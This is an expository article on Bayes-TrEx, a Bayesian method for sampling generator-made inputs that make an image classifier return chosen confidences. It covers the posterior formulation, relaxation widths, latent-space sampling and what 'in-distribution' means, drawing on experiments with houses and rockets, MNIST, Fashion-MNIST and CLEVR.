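# Bayesian sampling of test inputs that expose a classifier's behaviour

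## Classifiers, test sets and generators

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one probability for each class in a fixed list. People usually study one by running it on labelled pictures and counting the mistakes. In Bayesian sampling of test inputs, the investigator instead starts by choosing the probabilities, say 0.5 for the digit "1" and 0.5 for the digit "7", and a computer then searches for pictures that make the classifier return them. The search uses Bayesian statistics to favour pictures that could plausibly turn up in practice.

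Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method. *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, January 2020) tested it on simple drawings of houses and rockets and on handwritten digits. *BAYES-TREX* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), which the same four researchers presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, extended it to pictures of clothing and to rendered scenes and named it Bayes-TrEx. In an MIT news article, *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors*, Gordon (2021) suggests that a doctor could use it to find X-ray images that a diagnostic system gets wrong with high confidence, though the experiments involved nothing medical. The classifier for digits and clothing had four layers and about 1.2 million adjustable numbers, which is tiny by present standards, so the results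 don't measure how current models behave.

### From a picture to probabilities

The classifiers in question are neural networks: long chains of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on labelled examples. For *K* classes the last layer produces *K* raw scores, $s_1, \dots, s_K$, which can be of any size and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

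$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

If three classes have scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Their sum is 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's confidence in a class is the probability it gives that class. Only the gaps between scores matter, since the ratio of two probabilities is $e^{s_i - s_j}$; a lead of about 4.6 gives odds of 99 to 1. Because the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the picture shows, a plain digit classifier cannot answer "none of these". It gives a photograph of a shoe ten probabilities, just as it does a "7".

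The decision boundary between two classes consists of the inputs where those classes tie for the highest confidence. At the boundary between "1" and "7", a small change to the input can tip the classifier's answer to either digit. The two confidences can be 0.5 each, but they can also be 0.4 each, with the remaining 0.2 spread over other digits. The inputs that get exactly 0.5 and 0.5 are therefore only part of the boundary. They form a level set, which is the set of all inputs for which the classifier returns exactly the prediction target, meaning the confidences that the searcher asked for.

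A classifier's confidence may not match how often it is right. A classifier is calibrated if, at every confidence level, that share of its predictions is correct, so that about 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of that time were far too confident. For a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, confidence and accuracy differed by 16.5 percentage points on average. They traced part of the problem to training, which keeps rewarding higher confidence after the network already gets nearly every training image right. But Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image networks have too little confidence on images like those they trained on. Calibration is an average over a whole dataset, so neither finding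 is much help in judging the confidence on a single picture. When Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, ran a digit-recognition network on pictures of clothing, its uncertainty was mostly high, as it should be, but very low for some garments.

### What a test set leaves out

Developers usually evaluate a classifier on a test set, labelled images that they keep out of training. Three datasets recur in the work on Bayes-TrEx. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 pixels on a side. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows ten classes of clothing: T-shirt, trousers, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot. Both have 10,000 test images. CLEVR has 15,000 test images, which are computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in various colours on a plain surface. A CLEVR classifier has to recognise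 contents such as "one cube" or "two blue spheres". Booth and colleagues used a ready-made one from the dataset's creators, which was right only about 60% of the time.

Each CLEVR image is rendered from a scene graph, a structured list of the objects with their positions and properties, so the correct answer is known without anyone looking at the image. Labels for the digit and clothing images depend on human judgement, which is sometimes wrong.

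A test set of ten thousand images can have too few relevant examples to answer a specific question about a classifier. If a digit classifier gets 99% of them right, its 100 errors are spread over the 90 ways of mistaking one digit for another, or roughly one image for each. Some of those errors will be at middling confidence, which leaves almost no images for studying which "8"s the classifier confidently takes for "1"s. Images that split the classifier's confidence almost evenly between two digits are also scarce, because most people write digits legibly and training pushes confidence towards 1 on legible images. Booth and colleagues found 12 MNIST test images on which two digits each got between 40% and 60%.

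The number of examples of a rare behaviour grows only in proportion to the amount of data collected. If a behaviour appears once in 10,000 images, finding a hundred examples takes about a million images. More data from the same source also won't include kinds of input that the source lacks. CLEVR has no cones, so its test set provides no evidence of how the classifier would treat one.

### Generators and latent vectors

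A generator makes a new image from a latent vector, a short list of numbers usually written *z*. The same *z* gives the same image, and a small change in *z* usually changes the image slightly.

The most transparent kind of generator is a renderer, a program that draws a picture from a description. In the house-and-rocket experiment of Booth and colleagues, the description gave the width and height of a rectangle and the height of a triangle on top. A wide rectangle under a short triangle looks like a house, and a slim one under a tall triangle looks like a rocket. The program chose house or rocket with equal probability, then sampled the three numbers at random, with widths centred on 30 for houses and 10 for rockets. A classifier trained on 16,000 of these drawings reached 97.3% accuracy. Gradually shrinking the width turns a house into a rocket, and somewhere along the way the drawing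 crosses the classifier's decision boundary. CLEVR's renderer works the same way with a longer description.

Nobody can write down a comparable recipe for handwriting, so the MNIST generator has to be learned from examples. A variational autoencoder (VAE) does this with two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the image from them. In the MIT experiments, the encoder reduced a digit's 784 pixel values to five numbers, and the decoder turned those back into 784. Training also pushes the five numbers towards a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, the encoder is no longer needed. To make a new digit, one draws five numbers from the bell curve and runs the decoder on them. The results tend to look blurry because training aims for a small error across all pixels, and a soft grey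 edge keeps that error small when the exact position of a stroke is uncertain.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) also starts from random numbers, again five in these experiments. It trains two networks against each other. One produces images, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. A blurred digit is easy to identify as fake, so GAN images come out sharper. The usual problem is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few convincing styles and loses the variety of the original data.

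A diffusion model generates images more slowly. During training, a network learns to estimate the random noise that has been added to real images. To make a new digit, the model starts with 784 random pixel values and removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, until a digit remains. The starting noise serves as the latent vector, but it is as long as the image itself unless the model works on a compressed version of the image, as many do. Some variants also add fresh noise during generation, so the starting noise alone doesn't determine the result.

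All four let a searcher avoid the enormous number of useless images. An image made of 784 random pixel values is almost always static, whereas a decent generator given five random latent numbers will usually produce something that resembles a digit. A search over *z* therefore concentrates on images that look like digits.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Restricting the search to what a generator can make is not quite enough, because some of its outputs are far more typical than others. Bayes' rule is a way to weigh how typical something is against how well it fits an observation. Valdenegro-Toro explains the rule with a SARS-CoV-2 test, assuming that 0.1% of the population is infected and that the test is right 80% of the time for infected and healthy people alike. The rule can then be used to calculate how likely it is that someone who tests positive has the virus.

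Imagine 100,000 people taking the test. Of the 100 with the infection, 80 test positive. Of the 99,900 without it, 19,980 also test positive, because the test is wrong for one in five of them. So 80 of the 20,060 positive results belong to infected people, which is about 0.4%. The 0.1% is the prior, the probability before the evidence arrives. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis holds: 0.8 for a positive result in an infected person and 0.2 in a healthy one. The 0.4% is the posterior, the probability once the evidence is in. In symbols, for a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

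$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The result of the test quadruples the probability of infection and still leaves it very small, because the prior was so low.

In sampling test inputs, the hypotheses are pictures. The prior is the data distribution, which describes how plausible each picture is before considering the classifier's output. The likelihood measures how closely the classifier's output for a picture matches the prediction target (the next section gives the formula), and the posterior combines the two. A picture can match the target exactly and still have a very low posterior probability if hardly any real pictures look like it.

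The denominator $P(E)$ took one line of arithmetic in the medical example, but for pictures it would require a sum over everything the generator can produce, which is infeasible. The sampling algorithms depend on not needing it. Because $P(E)$ is the same for every hypothesis, we can find how much more probable one picture is than another by comparing their products of likelihood and prior. In the medical example, 80 to 19,980 likewise gives the odds of infection without the total.

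### Saliency maps and adversarial attacks

Saliency maps are one of two better-known techniques that are easy to confuse with this one. A saliency map is a heat map laid over a picture, brightest where the pixels mattered most to the classifier's answer. It needs an input to explain, and Booth and colleagues observe that researchers had mostly taken that input from the test set, which has the gaps described above. Their method supplies the picture, which can then be explained with a saliency map.

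An adversarial attack starts from an existing image and adjusts its pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the classifier gives a different answer. The same method can reach a target such as an even split between two classes. Booth and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells corgis from bread. Any image can be adjusted until both classes stand at 0.5, but the resulting picture would almost never occur and reveals little about how the classifier normally behaves. In the terms of the previous section, the attack optimises the likelihood without accounting for the prior.

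Some adversarial attacks also use a generator. In 2018, Zhao, Dua and Singh searched for adversarial examples in the latent space of a GAN, so the altered images still looked natural. Their search starts from a particular image and looks for a similar one that the classifier gets wrong, whereas Bayes-TrEx samples from the whole data distribution and does not have to stay close to an original image.

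## Writing a prediction target as a posterior distribution

To apply Bayes' rule to pictures, the investigator has to express the target prediction, such as an even split between "1" and "7", as a likelihood. Requiring an exact match leads to a formula that standard algorithms can't sample from, so Bayes-TrEx accepts near misses and gives them less weight the further they are from the target. How quickly the weight falls is a choice that affects which pictures are sampled.

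### Exact matches

Let $f(x)$ be the list of $K$ confidences that the classifier returns for an input $x$, and let $t$ be the prediction target, also a list of $K$ numbers that sum to 1. The level set is $\{x : f(x) = t\}$. With the data distribution $p(x)$ as the prior, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid f(x) = t) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(f(x) = t \mid x)$$

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so we can leave out the denominator. A trained classifier always returns the same confidences for the same input, so the likelihood is 1 on the level set and 0 everywhere else. The posterior is the data distribution with everything outside the level set removed.

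The level set is usually too thin to find by random sampling. Three numbers describe a drawing in the house-and-rocket world, so each drawing is a point in three-dimensional space. The drawings with a confidence of exactly 0.5 form a curved surface in that space. A surface has no volume (in mathematical terms, it has measure zero), so a random drawing has probability zero of landing on it.

Booth and colleagues point out that both of the usual search methods fail because of this. An algorithm that makes random moves compares the posterior at its current point with the posterior at the next, and both are zero almost everywhere. An algorithm that follows the slope of the posterior has no slope to follow where the posterior is zero all around a point, because it is flat there.

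General-purpose statistical software has the same problem. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, gives the example of a number *X* drawn from the standard bell curve, with the condition that $X^2 = 4$. The right answer is that *X* is 2 or −2 with equal probability. Some programs draw values of *X*, none of which satisfies the condition, and give every draw a weight of zero. Others make the user add artificial noise to the condition. Saad objects that this changes the model the user wanted, which Bayes-TrEx also does.

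For some targets, the exact level set is empty. Softmax outputs are strictly between 0 and 1, so no input gets a confidence of exactly 1, although computers round very high values up to 1.

### Two ways to accept near misses

In their 2020 paper, Booth and colleagues used the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of positive numbers that sum to 1. A draw from it therefore looks like the output of a classifier. They treated the classifier's real output as the centre of such a distribution and weighted each input by the density at the target:

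$$w(x) = \frac{\Gamma(a)}{\prod_k \Gamma(a f_k(x))} \prod_k t_k^{\,a f_k(x) - 1}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and *a* sets the tolerance, with larger values being stricter. For an even split between house and rocket, they used *a* = 10, which is quite lenient. A drawing at exactly 0.5 gets only 1.25 times the weight of one at 0.6, but 8.75 times the weight of one at 0.8.

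A zero in the target breaks this formula, because zero raised to a power is zero or infinite. That may be why their targets for handwritten digits contained no zeros. For a tie between "1" and "7", they asked for 0.46 each and 0.01 for each of the other eight digits. The matches were rough. With a VAE as the generator, the classifier's confidences missed this target by an average of 6.22 percentage points per class, or about 62 points over the ten classes.

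The 2021 version replaced the Dirichlet distribution with a Gaussian. Booth and colleagues introduced a noisy reading $u_k$ of each confidence, drawn from a bell curve around the true value:

$$u_k \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\left(f_k(x), \sigma^2\right)$$

They then asked which inputs could have produced a reading equal to the target. The relaxed posterior is

$$p(x \mid u = t) \;\propto\; p(x)\, \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_k \left(t_k - f_k(x)\right)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

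The classifier's output is available exactly, so the noise is artificial. It makes the likelihood positive everywhere and gives it a slope that leads towards the level set. The relaxation width σ was 0.05 in all the 2021 experiments, and the predictions matched the target much more closely than before. With a target of 0.5 each for "1" and "7", the classifier gave both classes an average probability of 0.49, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.03.

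Suppose the target is a confidence of 1 in some class, only that confidence counts, and σ is 0.05. An input at 0.95 is one σ away and gets a weight of exp(−0.5). An input at 0.80 is four σ away and gets exp(−8), so it would have to be exp(7.5), or about 1,800, times more likely under the prior to be equally probable under the posterior. Between 0.99 and 0.95, the ratio of weights is only 1.6 to 1, and a modest difference in the prior can reverse it. Setting the target to 1 at this width therefore amounts to asking for any confidence above about 0.9, and the prior mostly determines which of those inputs are sampled.

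### Shorter formulas for common targets

With a thousand classes, the full formula would compare a thousand confidences. Booth and colleagues avoid this for the targets they use most. For high confidence in class *i*, one reading is enough, because a confidence near 1 forces all the others towards 0:

$$u \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\left(f_i(x), \sigma^2\right), \qquad u = 1$$

A tie between classes *i* and *j* takes two readings:

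$$u_1 \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\left(|f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,\ \sigma_1^2\right), \qquad u_1 = 0$$

$$u_2 \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\min(f_i(x), f_j(x)) - \max_{k \neq i,j} f_k(x),\ \sigma_2^2\right), \qquad u_2 = 0.5$$

The first reading rewards equal confidence in the two classes, but confidences of 0.05 in each, with a third class at 0.9, would match it just as well. The second requires the weaker of the two classes to lead every other class by 0.5. Only a perfect split achieves that, so the second reading would be enough in exact arithmetic. The first adds a penalty for uneven confidences among near misses. An input with confidences of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 matches the first reading perfectly, but its lead is 0.35 instead of 0.5. This shortfall is three σ, which reduces the input's weight to about 1% of the maximum.

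For a tie among all ten digits, the difference between the highest and the lowest confidence should be zero:

$$u \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\max_i f_i(x) - \min_j f_j(x),\ \sigma^2\right), \qquad u = 0$$

### Sampling latent vectors instead of pictures

All these formulas contain $p(x)$, the plausibility of a picture, and for handwriting nobody has a usable formula for it. The generator offers a way round. If $x = g(z)$, where *g* is the generator, the algorithm can sample latent vectors and turn them into pictures afterwards:

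$$p(z \mid u = t) \;\propto\; p(z)\; p(u = t \mid g(z))$$

For a VAE or a GAN, $p(z)$ is the standard Gaussian, whose density is proportional to $\exp(-\lVert z \rVert^2 / 2)$, where $\lVert z \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared latent numbers. For CLEVR, it is the distribution over scene graphs. In both cases, $p(z)$ is quick to evaluate.

With five latent numbers, $\lVert z \rVert^2$ averages 5 under the prior. At σ = 0.05, a digit with $\lVert z \rVert^2 = 5$ and confidence 0.80 has the same posterior density as one with $\lVert z \rVert^2 = 20$ and confidence 0.95. Only about one in 800 latent vectors drawn from the prior lies that far out, so the sampler can move far into the tail of the prior, where digits are less plausible, to fit the target better.

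Researchers now use the same construction well beyond classifiers. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) multiplies a generative model's distribution by any reward function, and lists image generation, inverse problems and fitting models to human preferences among the uses. Sampling in latent space is much easier when the distribution over pictures has many separate peaks with flat regions between them. *Amortised Inference through One-Step Implicit Sampling* (2026) calls the move to latent space "outsourced sampling" and justifies it on the grounds that running the sampled latent vectors through *g* yields exactly the posterior over pictures, without correction. This holds even where $p(x)$ has no density in pixel space, as with a generator that turns five numbers into 784 pixel values.

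### Shrinking the width to zero

Booth and colleagues state that the relaxed posterior approaches the exact one as σ goes to zero. This claim requires a definition of the exact posterior, and the ordinary definition fails because it divides zero by zero. Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in widening the condition slightly and defining the exact posterior as the limit of the conditional distribution as the widening shrinks to zero. Different ways of widening the same condition can lead to different limits, which is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox.

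Suppose, for example, that a single latent number *z* has a standard normal prior, and that the classifier's confidence in some class crosses 0.5 at two points. It rises by 0.25 per unit of *z* at *z* = −1.5 and falls by 1.25 per unit at *z* = 1.5. Both points are equally plausible under the prior because it is symmetric around zero.

If we accept any confidence between 0.45 and 0.55, the accepted stretch of *z* is 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 wide around the gentle crossing and 0.1/1.25 = 0.08 wide around the steep one. The gentle crossing therefore gets about five times the posterior mass, and the ratio tends to exactly five as the band narrows. If we instead accept any *z* within 0.01 of a crossing, both stretches are equally wide and each crossing gets half the mass, even though both procedures converge on the same two points as their tolerances shrink.

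Saad's analysis shows that limits of this kind are sound when they use one fixed function of the input and a shrinking neighbourhood of its observed value. In Bayes-TrEx that function is the classifier's confidence, so the five-to-one answer is the right one. Measuring the confidence on another smooth scale, such as log-odds, wouldn't change it. At a confidence of 0.5, switching to log-odds multiplies both slopes by four, so their ratio stays the same.

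The five-to-one ratio means that if someone drew millions of inputs from the generator and kept those with confidence very close to 0.5, about five in six would come from the gentle crossing. The posterior correctly reflects how often each kind of ambiguous input turns up, but samples from it cover the decision boundary unevenly, because stretches where the confidence changes abruptly get few samples even if the inputs there are ordinary.

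The limit of small σ is not very useful for some targets. No input reaches a confidence of exactly 1, so shrinking σ would push the samples towards ever higher confidence without settling on a fixed level set. For these targets, σ helps define which inputs are being sought.

### The density on the constraint surface

Graham and Storkey (2017), in *Asymptotically exact inference in differentiable generative models*, give the general version of the slope effect. They consider any generator whose output varies smoothly with its random inputs, and condition on part of that output. For our purposes the generator and the classifier together form one long function from *z* to the confidences. Suppose *z* has *d* numbers and the target imposes *m* independent conditions. The latent vectors that meet them form a surface of dimension *d* − *m*, and on that surface the posterior density is

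$$\pi(z) \;\propto\; p(z)\, \left| J(z) J(z)^{\top} \right|^{-1/2}$$

*J* is the table of slopes, with one row for each condition and one column for each latent number. The vertical bars denote a determinant. With a single condition, the formula reduces to the prior divided by the steepness of the confidence, as in the example. Graham and Storkey describe the extra factor as an adjustment for the thickness of the surface, because a thin shell of near misses is thicker where the output changes slowly. The mathematics comes from the co-area formula, a theorem that Diaconis, Holmes and Shahshahani (2012) had already used in *Sampling From A Manifold* to obtain conditional densities on surfaces.

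Counting dimensions also shows which targets are feasible. One condition on five latent numbers leaves a four-dimensional surface of solutions. But a target that fixes all ten digit confidences imposes nine independent conditions, since the tenth confidence follows from the other nine. Five numbers can't in general satisfy nine equations, so such a generator probably can't produce an input with an exact ten-way tie. Sampling from the relaxed posterior still returns the inputs that come closest.

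Graham and Storkey connect the relaxation to an older technique, approximate Bayesian computation. Scientists use it with simulators that they can run but whose likelihood they can't calculate, for example in population genetics. They run the simulator with many parameter values and either keep the runs whose output falls within some tolerance of the real data or weight each run by a Gaussian of its distance from the data. The Gaussian version has the same formula as Bayes-TrEx, with the classifier's confidences in place of the simulated data, the prediction target in place of the observations, and σ as the tolerance. In approximate Bayesian computation, the tolerance can sometimes represent real measurement error, but according to Graham and Storkey, people more often choose it to reduce computing time. With a classifier, reducing computing time is the only reason for the tolerance.

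Their own method uses no tolerance. It starts from a latent vector that meets the condition, takes a step, and then solves a set of equations to return to the surface of vectors that meet it, so every sample matches to within rounding error. They tested it on a simulation of predator and prey populations with 100 observed values. Simple rejection with a very loose tolerance accepted none of a million runs. A better sampler worked with both a looser and a tighter tolerance, but even the tighter one produced spurious peaks in the estimates of two parameters. The constrained method reproduced the data exactly, and its estimates were grouped more tightly around the true values than those from the looser tolerance.

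The constrained method can also take larger steps along the surface because it corrects its position after each one. An ordinary sampler has to take tiny steps when the tolerance is small, because it must stay inside a thin shell around the surface.

This method has drawbacks for testing classifiers. When Graham and Storkey used it to fill in missing parts of MNIST digits with a VAE, each sample took about 40 times as long as with an ordinary sampler, and the results looked no better after they allowed for the difference in running time. It also needs a generator with continuous inputs, which rules out CLEVR scenes, where each object has one of a few fixed shapes, such as a cube or a sphere. Matching the target prediction to many decimal places rarely helps someone who wants to look at ambiguous digits, since a digit with a predicted probability of 0.49 is as informative as one with 0.50.

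### Choosing the width

A single value of σ can be strict for one target and lenient for another. With digits, for example, confidences near 1 are common and near-ties are rare. *RoCUS*, a method from the same MIT group for finding situations in which a robot behaves in a specified way, has a rule for setting the width. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, ask the user for a fraction α and then choose σ so that

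$$\int_{b^* - \sqrt{3}\sigma}^{b^* + \sqrt{3}\sigma} p(b)\, db = \alpha$$

Here *b* is the measured behaviour, *b*\* is its target value, and $p(b)$ is the distribution of *b* when situations are drawn from the prior. The user estimates $p(b)$ by running a batch of ordinary cases. The √3 comes from replacing the Gaussian with a flat distribution of the same standard deviation, which extends √3σ to each side. With this flat distribution, sampling from the posterior would mean drawing from the prior and discarding everything outside the band, and α is the fraction kept. For a target at the upper end of the scale, such as a confidence of 1, the band extends only downwards.

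Setting α to 0.01 therefore selects roughly the 1% of cases closest to the target. The rule works the same in metres and centimetres because σ scales with the units.

For a classifier, choosing σ to reach a fixed α would give different targets different widths. At σ = 0.05, the band for a confidence of 1 runs from about 0.91 upwards, and when the target is "4", it would contain a large share of clearly written "4"s. The band around 0.5 runs from 0.41 to 0.59 and contains very few digits. To reach an α of 0.01 for a tie, σ might have to grow until the band includes images that the classifier labels fairly confidently. The samples would then be typical images that match the target poorly, so a user interested in a rare prediction has to pick a small α and estimate $p(b)$ from a large batch.

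The confidences that Booth and colleagues report for mixtures of "8" and "9" show what happens when the Gaussian is too wide. The last column of the table gives the likelihood of an unmistakable "9", with confidences of 0 and 1, relative to that of a perfect match. This is calculated by applying the Gaussian formula with σ = 0.05 to the two confidences.

| Target for "8" / "9" | Average returned | Relative weight of an unmistakable "9" |
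|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.030 / 0.936 | 1 in 55 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.170 / 0.788 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.477 / 0.477 | effectively zero |

For the first target, the average confidence in "8" was less than a third of the target value, probably because unmistakable "9"s are so common under the prior that many are sampled despite a penalty of 55 to 1. At 0.2 and 0.8 the penalty is millions to 1, and most of the bias disappears. A small shortfall remains even when the target is split equally, where the two confidences add up to 0.954 rather than 1. The target gives the other eight digits zero confidence, and since confidence can't be negative, any error on those digits lowers the combined confidence in "8" and "9".

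A smaller σ would reduce the bias but make sampling harder. As a compromise, Booth and colleagues mention starting with a wide σ and gradually reducing it during the run.

### Houses and rockets

With handwriting, a strange result could come from the classifier or from a generator that has learned the data distribution badly. The house-and-rocket experiment removes the second possibility, because the program that draws the pictures is the data distribution. It draws the three numbers for each class from bell curves, keeping only positive values:

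| | House: mean (standard deviation) | Rocket: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle width | 30 (10) | 10 (5) |
| Rectangle height | 30 (10) | 30 (10) |
| Triangle height | 10 (2) | 8 (2) |

The rocket's triangle is tall only relative to its width. Booth and colleagues blurred the drawings slightly to make them easier to classify, then used the Dirichlet relaxation to target confident house predictions, confident rocket predictions and even splits between the two classes.

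The even splits had an average confidence of 51.0%. For comparison, Booth and colleagues drew 3,000 descriptions directly from the program, and far fewer of those gave a confidence between 45% and 55%. The confident drawings were further from their target of 99.9%, averaging 94.9% for both classes, with a minimum of 84.1% for houses and 86.4% for rockets. The relaxation may account for some of this gap. If Booth and colleagues kept *a* at 10, the Dirichlet weight for that target is highest at a confidence of about 98%, and a drawing at 95% still gets more than 60% of the maximum weight.

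Booth and colleagues also tried a data distribution that the classifier had not trained on, by adding a circle of random size and position to each drawing. Average confidence changed little in the confident cases, falling by 1.6% for rockets and rising by 1.1% for houses. For the ambiguous drawings, it rose by 4.9%, and the classifier was right 15% more often. They call this curious and don't explain it.

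Because we know the recipe, we can also work out which drawings ought to be ambiguous. When the triangle has a height of 9, halfway between the two averages, a house and a rocket are equally likely at a width of about 18. The rectangle's height should make no difference, since it follows the same bell curve in both classes. But the sampler mainly found two kinds of ambiguous drawings. Some had proportions between those of a typical house and a typical rocket, and others had extreme dimensions, such as a very low rectangle. This suggests that the classifier's answer depends partly on the ratio of width to height, even though the width alone is the better guide.

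## The generator as the definition of a plausible input

Booth and colleagues describe the inputs found by Bayes-TrEx as "in-distribution", in contrast to those from TensorFuzz, a testing tool that looks for rare inputs that cause faults such as numerical errors. They mean the generator's distribution, since nothing else in the posterior represents plausibility. As evidence, they present a two-dimensional map of the latent space, where samples that split the classifier's confidence between "1" and "7", or between pullover and shirt, lie close to random draws from the same generator. The map supports the claim that the samples resemble other generated images, but whether they also resemble real handwriting, or anything a digit reader would meet in practice, depends on the generator.

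### Meanings of "in-distribution"

An input can be in-distribution in the sense that it has a high density under the generator. But a VAE's decoder turns every latent vector into a picture, including vectors between the regions for "4" and "9". These vectors can have a high density and still decode to a smudge that nobody would write.

An input with a high density may also be nothing like the generator's typical output, especially when there are many latent numbers. For *d* standard Gaussian numbers, the density is highest at *z* = 0. The chance of drawing a vector of length *r* also depends on how much room there is at that distance:

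$$p(r) \;\propto\; r^{d-1}\, e^{-r^2/2}$$

The density of a draw's length $r$ peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$, where $d$ is the number of latent numbers. With five latent numbers the peak is at 2, and only about 4% of draws have a length below 1. For a diffusion model that starts from 784 random pixel values, the peak is near 28, and nearly all draws have lengths between 26 and 30. The density at the zero vector is about $10^{170}$ times higher than at a point of length 28, but the volume near zero is so small that in practice no draw lands there.

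In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards images of very high density. The results were blank, cartoon-like or blurry, depending on the noise level at which the steering began, although the training photographs included no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never produced images with such high densities. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its density, and density correlated strongly (97%) with how much the image file could be compressed. A search for the highest point of the posterior could therefore end at a nearly featureless picture, which is a reason to draw samples instead.

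Samples from the posterior are typical only of the inputs that meet the target. If such inputs make up one in a billion of the generator's images, the sampler can still return thousands of them, and the samples don't show how rare such inputs are.

"In-distribution" can also mean similar to the training data, but taken to the extreme, this definition would favour copies. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) examined 1,000 images that a standard diffusion model generated for classes with few training examples, and found that they clustered around individual training images. Such near-copies are very similar to the training data but add almost nothing to a test set. The definition would also count a perfectly legible "7" as dissimilar if the training set lacked its style.

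Finally, an input may be likely to occur in use. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that swerves badly when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. Knowing this is of little help to someone who will deploy the car only in New York City, where milder swerving around pedestrians matters more. They therefore use the prior to model deployment conditions, which can differ from those during development.

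In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) show how far two measures of rarity can disagree. They first ranked the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, by how isolated each image was from the others. The 25 most isolated were spread over many classes. They then ranked the images by a density estimate from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million varied images. Of the 25 rarest by this measure, 60% were birds and 24% were planes, including many ostriches and stealth aircraft. Park and Um call this second measure a world prior, but it measures what is scarce in a very large image collection, and what is scarce there may be common elsewhere, as ostriches would be in photographs from an ostrich farm.

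### The classifier's training distribution and the searcher's

The data distribution in Bayes-TrEx doesn't have to match the classifier's training distribution. Booth and colleagues allow four relations between the two, each suited to a different question.

| Data distribution, relative to the classifier's training distribution | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Classifier and generator both trained on all of MNIST | Which ordinary digits get this prediction? |
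| Narrower | Same classifier, generator trained without "8"s | What does the classifier confidently take for an "8"? |
| Overlapping | CLEVR scenes with cones added and cubes removed | How does it treat a new object among familiar ones? |
| Disjoint | Classifier trained on 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9; generator trained on the other five digits | What does it do with classes it has never seen? |

In the first two rows, the samples are in-distribution for both the classifier and the searcher. In the last row, they are all out-of-distribution for the classifier, which is the purpose of the test. The same is true in another case that Booth and colleagues study, where a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers is given handwritten digits.

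With a learned generator, even the first row is an approximation. A GAN that drops some styles of handwriting produces a narrower distribution than intended. A VAE that blurs its digits produces a distribution that only partly overlaps the one the classifier trained on, because the training digits were sharp. When the classifier splits its confidence between classes on a blurred digit, the cause could be the digit's shape or the unfamiliar blur.

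The second row has a similar problem. If the generator cannot produce an "8", every confident prediction of "8" is a mistake. But a GAN trained on the other nine digits might still combine parts of a "3" and a "0" into something people would read as an "8", so someone has to inspect the results. By contrast, a renderer with no cubes in its list of shapes can't draw one by accident.

### Hand-written and learned distributions

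That certainty is the main advantage of a hand-written distribution like the one for CLEVR. The investigator specifies which shapes, colours and positions can occur and how often, and so knows exactly what every sampled scene contains. Removing cubes or adding cones takes a small edit. The investigator can also match the frequencies to the expected use, whereas a learned generator's frequencies depend on the images people collected.

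The disadvantage is that the investigator's recipe then defines what is plausible. This does little harm for CLEVR, because the classifier's training images came from a renderer too. For street scenes, a recipe that picks each object independently would miss that prams tend to come with adults, and it would leave out anything its author didn't think of. A learned generator picks up such regularities without anyone describing them, but nobody can list what it has left out.

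### What FID measures

To judge their learned generators, Booth and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better:

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 11.83 | 29.44 |
| VAE | 72.33 | 87.89 |

FID depends on Inception-v3, an image network trained on photographs, which converts each picture into a long list of features. The evaluator calculates the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these features, once for real images (*r*) and once for generated ones (*g*). The score is the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances:

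$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The GANs' lower scores are consistent with their sharper images and are a reason to prefer GANs as the prior. However, Booth and colleagues used VAEs to find ambiguous digits because sampling with the GANs rarely succeeded.

The absolute values mean less than the comparison, because Booth and colleagues calculated each score from only 1,000 samples, and even a perfect generator gets a worse FID from a smaller sample. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) calculated the FID of real photographs as if a generator had produced them. Compared with the full ImageNet training set of 1.2 million photographs, 50,000 real images had an FID of 0.85 and 10,000 had an FID of 4.13.

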